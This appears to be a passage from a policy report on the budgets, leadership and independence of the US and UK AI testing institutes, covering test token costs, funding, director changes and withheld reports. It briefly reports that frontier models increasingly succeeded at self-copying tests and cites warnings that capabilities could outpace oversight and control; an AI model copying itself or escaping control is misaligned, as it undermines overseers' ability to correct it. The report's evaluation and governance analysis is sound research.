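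|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, testers could use more than 600 times as much computing and learn almost nothing new. The maths result is less certain than it looks, because the study used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

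AISI's briefing reports a gain of about 25% on software engineering tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This suggests that 1 million is too low, but many published tests already allow far more, and raising the budget beyond their limits added little.

Feedback also affects how much extra tokens help. In one version of the experiment, the software marked each answer right or wrong and let the model try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens then added 15.5 points, compared with 8.3 without feedback. The cyber tests all used feedback, which is reasonable because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. But a model that gives medical advice seldom gets such feedback.

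The evidence for larger token budgets is therefore strongest in cybersecurity. All ten models that AISI tested on short cyber tasks were still improving when they reached the limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models on two simulated networks. It also reports no plateau, with gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

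### What longer test runs cost

A single long run is cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The testing company Irregular, which did the research with AISI, paid from less than $1 to about $100 per run, depending on the difficulty.

The total cost depends on how many runs the testers need. Running a model five times on each of 71 tasks at $10 a run would cost $3,550. Testing twenty models this way would cost $71,000, about half the salary of one of NIST's proposed evaluation scientists. For tests of this length, even the small US center can afford the computing, and staff are the larger expense.

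That could change as the tasks get longer. AISI mentions a test by the research group Epoch in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software. At $60 for 50 million tokens, a billion would cost $1,200. Five runs on each of 100 such tasks would cost $600,000 per model, and testing ten models would cost $6 million, more than half of the US center's annual budget. Falling token prices would reduce this, but newer models may use more tokens.

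Each further point of improvement in the score also takes more tokens than the last. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 50% would take roughly 660 million tokens, about 13 times as many as reaching 30%.

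Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeed. Here is how it might change for one hard task (with invented costs):

| Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5% | $40 |
| $10 | 30% | $33 |
| $40 | 40% | $100 |

AISI suggests finding the budget at which this cost is lowest, which is $10 per attempt here. That helps avoid waste, but it may be too low a limit for a safety test. A criminal who expects to steal a million dollars would pay $100 for a successful attack, so testers also need to know how the model performs at the higher budget.

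AISI is trying to reduce these costs by predicting the results of long runs from shorter ones. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra computing stops revealing new abilities. If either method works, evaluators could save the longest runs for the tasks that need them.

### The US budget

For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ. In its 2027 request, NIST lists the center's existing budget as $11 million and asks to raise it to $27 million.

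About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations. NIST says it would publish 8 test reports in 2027 with the increase and 4 without it, rising to 12 and 5 by 2029.

If the extra $16 million paid only for additional reports, each one would cost $4 million in 2027 and about $2.3 million in 2029. These figures overstate the cost of a report, because the money would also pay for tests that the center doesn't publish. The number of reports is a poor measure of success because reports can be inaccurate or unused, and the center could meet the target with short reports on easy benchmarks.

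NIST's total AI staff is also small. NIST had 81 AI positions in 2025 and 93 in 2026, including those outside the center, and the request would raise the number to 127.

AI is the only program that would gain money under NIST's request, which cuts the agency's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. Most of the cut comes from removing $663 million for one-off projects that Congress had chosen, but NIST would still lose 28% of the remainder. The request cuts fundamental and applied measurement research by $53 million, and cybersecurity and privacy by $4.5 million.

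Those cuts could also affect AI testing. NIST's advice on error bars comes from a long tradition of measurement research, and its tests of hacking ability need people who understand computer security. If a government pays for more AI tests while cutting such fields, the quality of the results may not improve.

The same one-off projects inflated the previous year's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that NIST's total funding rose by $690 million between fiscal 2025 and 2026, while funding for its own laboratory research fell by $13 million. The White House had wanted to cut that research by $150 million, but Congress rejected most of the cut.

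Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version in May by 32 votes to 28 (fedbudgetguy, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*). It would give NIST's research $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026, according to the committee's Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text, dated 12 November, is still a committee draft (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST, but such a statement has no effect on spending until Congress passes a budget.

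The government is running on a temporary funding measure that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such measures usually continue the previous year's spending, so the center can't count on the $27 million, even though the fiscal year it was meant for began in October.

### A bill to fund the center until 2032

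A House bill would give the center a basis in law and a longer planning period. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorization sets how much Congress may provide, but a separate spending law has to provide the money each year, so the center could still get $10 million even if the bill passes.

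The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called his own figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also proposed removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He withdrew both amendments and said nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but didn't want the issue to hold up the bill.

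The limit on experts could matter as much as the money. If the center had $100 million but could hire only a few people, it would have to buy most of its testing from outside companies. That might work for routine tests, but the center would still need its own specialists to judge the contractors' work.

The bill still needed a vote in the full House after the committee approved it. By November the center did not have the new name proposed in the bill or a larger budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year and calls it "tiny".

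### The UK budget

UK AISI has more money, planned over a longer period. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). DSIT says this is enough to "maintain current operations". The figures are a guide, and DSIT can move money between programmes.

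Inflation reduces what a flat budget can buy. At 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, 16% less than the institute had in 2025/26. At 3%, it would be worth 19% less. Pay for AI specialists may also rise faster than general prices.

DSIT plans to fund older kinds of measurement more generously. The budget of the National Measurement System, which funds the UK's measurement laboratories, is due to rise from £130 million to £145 million over the same period, a small increase after allowing for 2% inflation. It is odd for the government to plan a real-terms cut for the institute whose subject is changing fastest.

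The government changed course a year later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October, for testing, research and technical standards. The effect depends on how many years the Treasury spreads it over. The table shows three possibilities, assuming 2% inflation and equal annual amounts:

| Plan | Budget in 2029/30 | In 2025/26 prices | Change from £66 million |
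|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | £60 million | £55 million | −16% |
| £120 million over the four years from 2026/27 | £90 million | £83 million | +26% |
| £120 million over the three years from 2027/28 | £100 million | £92 million | +40% |

Both ways of spending the new money by 2029/30 would turn the planned cut into a large increase. If the Treasury spent it sooner, the institute could grow faster but might then have to shrink again.

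### How large is the gap?

The Associated Press puts the US center's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's, which implies that £60 million is worth about $80 million. If Britain's additional money raises the institute's annual budget to between £90 million and £100 million, the US center's $10 million would be a twelfth or thirteenth of it. With the $27 million NIST requested, the center would have between a fifth and a quarter of the institute's budget.

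The comparison makes the US effort look smaller than it is. NIST has about $45 million for AI work outside the center, which funds research on statistics and evaluation frameworks that evaluators in any country can use. The center can also call on other agencies, whose spending on AI tests isn't part of its budget. All of NIST's AI work gets about $55 million, roughly 70% of what the UK institute has.

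But the UK figure is also incomplete. The institute shares with other researchers, but has priority access to, computing from public programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. A fairer comparison would count all the people and computing that each government uses to evaluate AI, but neither government publishes those totals.

The EU spends differently because it needs harmonised standards for its AI Act. Even a large testing institute wouldn't make up for the EU's small grants to standards experts, because people would still have to write the standards.

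### The case for sustained funding

The four arguments for long-term funding are that tests become less useful over time, tracking trends requires repeated measurement, standards take years to develop, and experts leave if their jobs are insecure. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Tests become less useful as AI models improve. Within a year, models went from solving none of UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks to solving most of them. An institute that got a single grant to build a set of tests would have little use for them two years later, and it would also need people who understood the old tests well enough to make better ones.

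There is also good evidence that measurements need to be repeated. UK AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If models can complete one-hour tasks today, they would complete 2.8-hour tasks a year later at the first rate and 5.9-hour tasks at the second. An institute that had stopped measuring in November would therefore have forecast less than half the task length implied by the February estimate.

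Repeated measurement doesn't always need a bigger budget, though. Once the software exists, running a new model on old tasks is cheap, as the figures for short cyber tasks show. Keeping results comparable when the tasks and token limits change costs more, because testers have to rerun older models under the new conditions.

The EU's experience shows that standards take years to develop, and annual budgets are poorly suited to such long work. In March 2026, almost halfway through the fiscal year, the White House and other parts of the executive branch were still reviewing NIST's plan for spending its 2026 money. A scientist who joins a standards committee in such a year can't be sure of having the job or the travel money needed to finish the work.

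However, secure funding wouldn't necessarily make the work faster. The EU's emergency measures changed the procedure, and NIST still hasn't finalized its draft guideline on benchmarks, though comments closed in March. More staff might have helped NIST finish sooner, but so might making the guideline a priority. A sensible funder would ask for a timetable along with the budget.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that insecure funding drives experts away. The US center has lost staff, and NIST's report on monitoring came out after half its authors had left the agency. But these people may have left because of higher pay elsewhere, changes in leadership, or disagreement with the center's new priorities. The UK institute has a longer-term budget and a large technical staff, but its greater funding and different political situation could also explain the staffing. To help separate these causes,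 the two governments could publish how many specialists leave each year and ask them why they left.

If job insecurity does lead testers to leave, governments would lose their experience as well as the money spent on hiring replacements. A new tester can read the code for a cyber range in a few weeks, but may not know which odd result last year came from a broken tool. Logs and documentation help preserve this knowledge and are worth paying for even if turnover stays high.

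### Nobody knows how much is enough

Critics of larger budgets can point out that nobody has shown what sum would be enough. Obernolte's two figures differ by a factor of five, and he withdrew the higher one because he couldn't justify an exact amount. NIST gives more detail by listing staff positions and reports, but it doesn't explain why the country needs eight reports in 2027 instead of five or fifteen.

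This is a good reason to ask for better estimates, but it only weakly supports keeping the budget at $10 million, since nobody has shown that amount is enough either. The center could list the models it expects to test, the risks it will test for, the number of runs it needs for a given margin of error and the cost of replacing old tests. Congress could then see what it would give up by choosing a lower budget. For example, it might decide to pay for cyber tests of every leading model but only one laboratory study a year.

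The estimates would need regular revision. A budget based on runs of 50 million tokens could be far too small if useful tests start to need a billion, or too large if AISI finds a reliable way to predict the results of long runs from short ones.

### Private and non-profit testers

Private and non-profit groups could do much of the testing. Irregular used its own tasks and found that larger budgets had the same effect that AISI reported. AISI's briefing relies partly on software tasks from METR, a non-profit evaluator. For routine tests, a grant to groups that already have the tools might add more than a second public laboratory.

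The problem is who chooses and pays the tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI currently rely on companies' own tests or on testers they select.

The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse between AI developers and auditors. It would accredit auditors who meet minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. A developer would still pay for its audit but could no longer pick a lenient auditor. The fees would also give new auditing firms a steadier income, so the market might not depend on the few best-connected firms.

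The plan handles the choice of auditor well, but it has two weaknesses. Companies would join voluntarily, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out unless customers or insurers insisted on an audit. The clearinghouse would also need agreed standards for accrediting auditors, and NIST's main guideline on running benchmark tests is still a draft, so the plan would increase the need for public work on measurement, at least in the first few years.

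The federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it wants private auditors to do the testing under federal oversight. This would put some distance between politicians and the results. But officials would still oversee the clearinghouse, and a government could try to influence the results through the accreditation rules.

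Governments would still have to run the tests that depend on classified knowledge. They could spend public money first on those tests and on shared methods, while accredited auditors did more of the routine work.

### What money can't buy

A larger budget wouldn't guarantee access to models. UK AISI had far more money than the US center in September 2026, but its access to new American models was still interrupted. The US center has signed agreements with most of the leading developers despite its tiny budget.

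Funding alone doesn't make an institute independent, and it matters where the support comes from. OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give the center more money and backing, according to ABC News. The center found two security flaws in one of OpenAI's products in 2025, so the company knows what testers can find and its view deserves some weight. But OpenAI also has a clear interest, since a favourable government test could reassure customers and a well-funded federal center could strengthen the case against stricter state laws.

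This connection is already part of the debate in Congress. Roll Call reports that Obernolte is also working with Democrat Lori Trahan on a bipartisan draft that would give the center a legal basis and override many state AI laws. A company could gain more from the override of state laws than it would lose from federal testing. The center could still be a good investment, but legislators should judge its budget separately from whether states may regulate AI.

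Public work can also come to depend on companies for model credits. Besides the money for UK AISI, the UK's October package includes a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits could make expensive research possible, and the laboratory isn't meant to test those companies' models. But if an evaluation institute accepted a similar offer, a developer could cut short the tests of its own models by reducing the credits, so the institute would need enough public money to finish them without the company's help.

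## Mandate, leadership and independence of the evaluation bodies

Money and access are of little use to an evaluation body without a stable list of things to measure, leaders who stay, and freedom to publish its results. UK AISI has mostly had these. The US center that tests advanced AI, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and CAISSI since, lost two directors in 2026, and Congress has asked why some of its reports stopped appearing.

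### How each loss does damage

Suppose an institute measures every year how often the best AI model gives biased advice to job applicants, and finds a rate of 20% in the first year and 15% in the second. Then a new minister drops the subject, and three years later another minister brings it back. The old test is out of date by then, so the institute writes a new one, and that year's best model gives biased advice 18% of the time. The increase could mean that models have become worse or that the new test is harder.

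The institute can find out whether models have improved by running the second-year model on the new test. If that model gives biased advice 30% of the time on it, models have improved a lot. But this works only if the institute still has access to the old model, and developers often withdraw closed models. An institute that measures continuously can run the old and new tests side by side while the same models are available. So the list can stay stable while the questions change, as long as the institute keeps measuring the same property and overlaps the old and new tests.

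The AI Security Institute kept returning to one narrow set of its cyber tasks, which is the only reason it could see that progress on them was speeding up.

Losing a director does less obvious damage. A director decides which tests to keep when money is short, negotiates with developers, and argues with ministers who would prefer to keep a finding private. Someone who expects to leave in a few months has little reason to start a two-year series of tests or to argue with a minister.

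Limits on publishing can make the public record misleading even if every report is accurate. Suppose a center finds serious flaws in 3 of 10 models. If it publishes all 7 clean results but only 1 of the 3 bad ones, readers see flaws in 1 of 8 models, or about 13% instead of 30%. If it publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether a model did well, did badly or was never tested.

### New instructions for the US center

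In June 2025, the Commerce Department told the center to focus on "demonstrable" risks and to compare American AI with that of foreign rivals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified this by saying that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

A rule against speculative subjects is an understandable way for a center with about $10 million a year to choose what to test, but a center that waits until a risk is demonstrable will have no earlier results to compare with. Testing is also how governments find out whether a risk exists. In 2023, the best models nearly always failed UK AISI's tests of self-copying, and an official looking for demonstrable risks could reasonably have dropped the subject. UK AISI kept testing, and by summer 2025 the best models succeeded more often than not.

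The center's list of tasks has been fairly stable since then, and the switch to "super intelligence" in autumn 2026 changed little besides its wording. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The switch probably hinders measurement only slightly. NIST's newest drafts use the new term, but the international standards committees don't, so someone will have to change it back before a committee can use the text.

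### Two directors gone in four months

The center's leadership has been much less stable than its tasks. In April 2026, the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Washington Post's sources said officials had pushed him out because of his work at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration (Сизов, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, 2026).

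A former employee of an AI developer may have a conflict of interest when judging that developer's models or those of its rivals. Governments can usually manage this by keeping the person out of particular decisions. If the center excludes everyone who has worked at a leading laboratory, it loses many of the people who best understand the models it tests.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and later worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026) reports in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that the administration gave no reason. But a Commerce official indicated that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary, Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director,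 and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. On 8 November, ABC News reported that the center still didn't have one.

If Fall's job was always temporary, his departure needn't mean there was a quarrel. But in that case the center has had no permanent director since April, except during Burns's few days, and this has been the busiest period in its history.

It is harder to show that this reduced the center's work. Under Fall, the center signed agreements with three more developers and continued to assess Chinese models. NIST's guideline on benchmark tests has remained a draft through all the changes, but a small staff might have been just as slow under one director.

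### The missing reports

In August 2026, Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. In November, ABC News also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not respond to specific questions about it.

The gap is mainly in reports on American models, so a company comparing two of them has little information to guide its choice. NIST did publish its draft on uplift tests on 24 November, and the center published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after that model's release in June.

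The center can have good reasons to withhold a result, for example if the report describes a security hole that the developer hasn't yet fixed or a model that it hasn't announced. But these reasons seldom prevent the center from publishing the model's name, the subject of the test and the main score a few months later.

Companies can also restrict what evaluators publish. Liam Byrne MP, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, complained to the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). An evaluator's freedom to publish therefore needs protection from developers as well as from ministers.

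### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October 2026, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's dismissal, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal.

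The official reason is that coordination problems with the Commerce Department required bringing the center's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. This is plausible, because vetting new models involves several departments and other parts of government had sometimes overlooked the center. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate work on cyber vulnerabilities. Сизов notes that the center was not among the agencies it named. ABC News also reports the view that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

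Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But the September request to withhold new models from UK AISI reportedly came from Cairncross's office, so one of the center's new managers already has a stake in who tests American models and when.

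The administration has published no rule on whether the White House can read, edit or block a draft report. It is also unclear who would answer to Congress for doing so. Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross all have some authority over the center, and in October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy.

The center had little formal independence even before its reporting line changed. Lutnick, a politician, runs its parent department and had already used its DeepSeek results politically. But at NIST, career scientists and an established publication process stood between the testers and the politicians, and the new reporting line bypasses both. An unfavorable report by the center on a leading American model would do a lot to reassure the critics.

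### From safety to security in Britain

The UK institute's mandate changed a few months before the American one. On 24 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, argued that Britain could gain the economic benefits of AI only if it dealt with the risks, and that the new name better described the institute's work. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office, and was to cooperate more closely with defence and intelligence bodies. Kyle said its work did not centre on freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which his department would address through other programmes.

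Kyle said the staff had always focused on the security subjects, which is only partly right. When the UK government founded the institute, it listed harms to society among the risks of AI, including chatbots that gave biased advice or promoted radical views. Outsiders can't tell whether the change interrupted a series of bias measurements, because the institute published few results in its early years.

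The narrowing was also less complete than it sounded. Kyle kept the institute concerned with risks from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a benchmark that is closer to everyday use than to weapons or hacking. It is based on how real users probe an AI system's identity, in five languages and in both text and speech.

The next change came with a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. On 22 July 2026, he moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, and distributed the functions of its old parent department among others, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out. (The institute's own website still named the old department at the end of November.)

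Both governments therefore brought their testers closer to the head of government in 2026. The British move was easier for outsiders to follow because the government announced it in a public document and transferred the whole institute. But the institute's new department, the Cabinet Office, also leads AI adoption across the civil service, and a new AI Taskforce nearby is meant to promote growth. An unfavourable test of a model the government wants to use could embarrass the institute's own department.

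Britain's leadership changes were milder. Jade Leung had been both chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She left both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons, and the government made her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute keeps some of her experience, but her new roles, like her old ones, combine overseeing the testers with advising the politicians who use their results.

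### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, the directors of the AI Security Institute sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter about the growing risks of AI. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published it the next day in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and Burnham read two passages to a committee of senior MPs.

In the first passage, according to Byrne's transcript, the directors warn that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They say it is highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without people. In the second, they write that they believe AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and again stress their uncertainty.

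The directors gave the Prime Minister a plain warning in time for him to act on it. But the warning was a forecast based on their judgement, which another laboratory can't repeat in the way it can try to repeat a test. The public therefore has to rely more on the directors' reputation for independence than it would for a test score.

The letter became public because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). Publication also suited his plans, since he was calling for international agreement on keeping humans in control of AI. A letter criticising a government policy for making AI more dangerous would be a harder test of the institute's freedom to publish.

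Burnham gave the institute more work at the same time. It is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and he offered its expertise to AI companies and other countries. He also wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks, and suggested to the MPs that these experts might work inside the laboratories. They would probably learn more there than visitors running a four-day test, but they would depend on the company for office space, data and daily cooperation.

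Burnham credited a Conservative predecessor, Rishi Sunak, with founding the institute. It has since survived a change of governing party and a further change of Prime Minister without a law to protect it. Cross-party support has so far given it some of the protection that a statute would.

### How much the institutes should measure

The case for limiting the programme to severe risks builds on the argument from secrecy. Few other organisations can test for those risks, whereas a university can test whether a chatbot treats two job applicants differently. Deciding what counts as bias would also draw the testers into political disputes, though security work can do so too, as the arguments over the DeepSeek results showed.

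The case for a broader programme is based on harms that are already happening. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The committee heard of AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and of AI that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It found that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but none coordinates the work, so people can be harmed without getting redress.

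This argument strongly supports measuring discrimination, but it gives less support for having UK AISI do it. The committee itself wants an AI law and a new regulator, which would need reliable tests. The institute could help design those tests without running them all. Everyday reliability would fit the institute's own programme better because it also affects security. For example, a model that succeeds at an attack half the time poses a different threat from one that always succeeds.

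Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to support the private assurance market, the firms that test AI for paying customers. It could develop its Inspect software into the industry's common tool and help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. A separate body, the UK Accreditation Service, would certify the firms. They cite a government estimate that the British industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support.

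Their best argument is that, after the 17-day interruption in access, the institute should have useful work that doesn't rely on American developers sharing their newest models. This argument doesn't depend on that forecast. The risk is that an institute responsible for helping an industry grow may be slower to point out that the industry's tests are poor. Leaving certification to another body reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

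### Would more subjects overstretch the staff?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn the institute against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. They accept that the institute could free up capacity by doing less pre-release testing, and advise it not to become a research funder or lead the government's use of AI. They give no staffing figures to support the warning, and the institute's published staff total doesn't show how many people work on each subject.

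The answer depends on which staff the new work needs. Suppose the institute has 100 technical staff, 20 of whom are engineers who run the test software for everyone else. A new bias programme needs ten specialists in statistics and employment, whom the institute hires, and five of the existing engineers. The institute now has 10% more staff, but its older programmes have lost a quarter of their engineering time. It could hire five more engineers, but it pays less than private companies do. (All the staff numbers are invented apart from the rough total.)

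Lost engineering time could do harm. UK AISI took three days to notice the July 2026 incident, which happened in tests without live monitoring. If the engineers who build controls like live monitoring have more projects to support, they may miss more problems like this.

There is some evidence, however, that the AI Security Institute can manage several subjects at once. In May and June 2026, it published the benchmark on AI identity and a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and it signed a research agreement with its Australian counterpart. But outsiders can't see what it postponed to do this work, and its new duties for the G20 will take up more of its time.

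The risk of overstretching staff is therefore a good reason to give new subjects their own staff, but not to leave those subjects unmeasured. The institute could test for this by adding one subject and checking whether its results on new frontier models then take longer to appear. NIST splits the work between its Information Technology Laboratory and the center, which protects the center's specialists as long as the two units share their methods.

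### Ways to protect the testers

Four common designs would each have dealt with different parts of the US center's trouble in 2026:

| Design | Dismissal of the director | Missing reports | White House reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute listing the center's tasks | Little effect | Helps only if it covers publication | Could forbid it |
| A separate agency | Little effect if the president can still dismiss the director | Some help | Would make it harder |
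| A fixed term for the director | Helps if courts uphold limits on dismissal | Indirect help | Indirect help |
| A duty to publish | No effect | Most help | Would limit the damage |

A statute would mainly stop a minister from changing the mandate with an announcement, as Lutnick and Kyle both did. The House bill would give the US center a statutory basis. The British government has become less specific since it promised its institute a statutory footing. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A statute should probably name broad risks instead of particular tests, because Parliament and Congress can't amend a law every time a benchmark becomes too easy.

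A separate agency would put more distance between testers and politicians, but its supporters disagree about what powers it should have. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making UK AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, and opposes turning it into a regulator. The campaign group ControlAI wants UK AISI to become a regulator, and the US institute to become an agency outside the Commerce Department that can enforce safety standards. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls for a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development.

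Combining testing and enforcement in one body makes measurement harder, because once a score can keep a product off the market, the developer has a strong reason to dispute it and ministers have a reason to put pressure on the testers. If the bodies were separate, the regulator could take responsibility for the decision and the testers would only have to defend their methods. However, an agency at arm's length from ministers might find it harder to get a warning to the Prime Minister in a day.

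Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an independent industry body modelled on FINRA, according to Сизов. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the American brokerage firms it oversees. This model would protect testers from politicians much better than from the companies they test.

A fixed term would have made Burns's dismissal more awkward but might not have prevented it. President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after weak employment figures, even though the position has a four-year term. The bureau kept publishing the figures under an acting head because it had an established series and a public timetable. Recent Supreme Court decisions on federal agencies could also make it harder to protect a director from dismissal.

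A duty to publish looks like the most useful of the four designs for measurement, and it costs little. The US road safety agency shares its crash test data with the public, as ABC News notes, and medical researchers register clinical trials before they know the results. An AI institute could similarly register each test when it begins and publish a short summary within, say, 90 days of the model's release. The summary would give the property tested, the level of access, the settings and the score with its uncertainty. If the institute had to withhold something, it would explain why to a committee of legislators who could see secret material, and the public register would still record that the test took place.

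Developers might refuse to share models early if they knew the results would become public. Delaying publication to allow time to fix security holes would meet their most reasonable objection, and a company that still refused would at least have to explain why. Both institutes could start a register without a new law, but a minister could close a register that has no basis in law.
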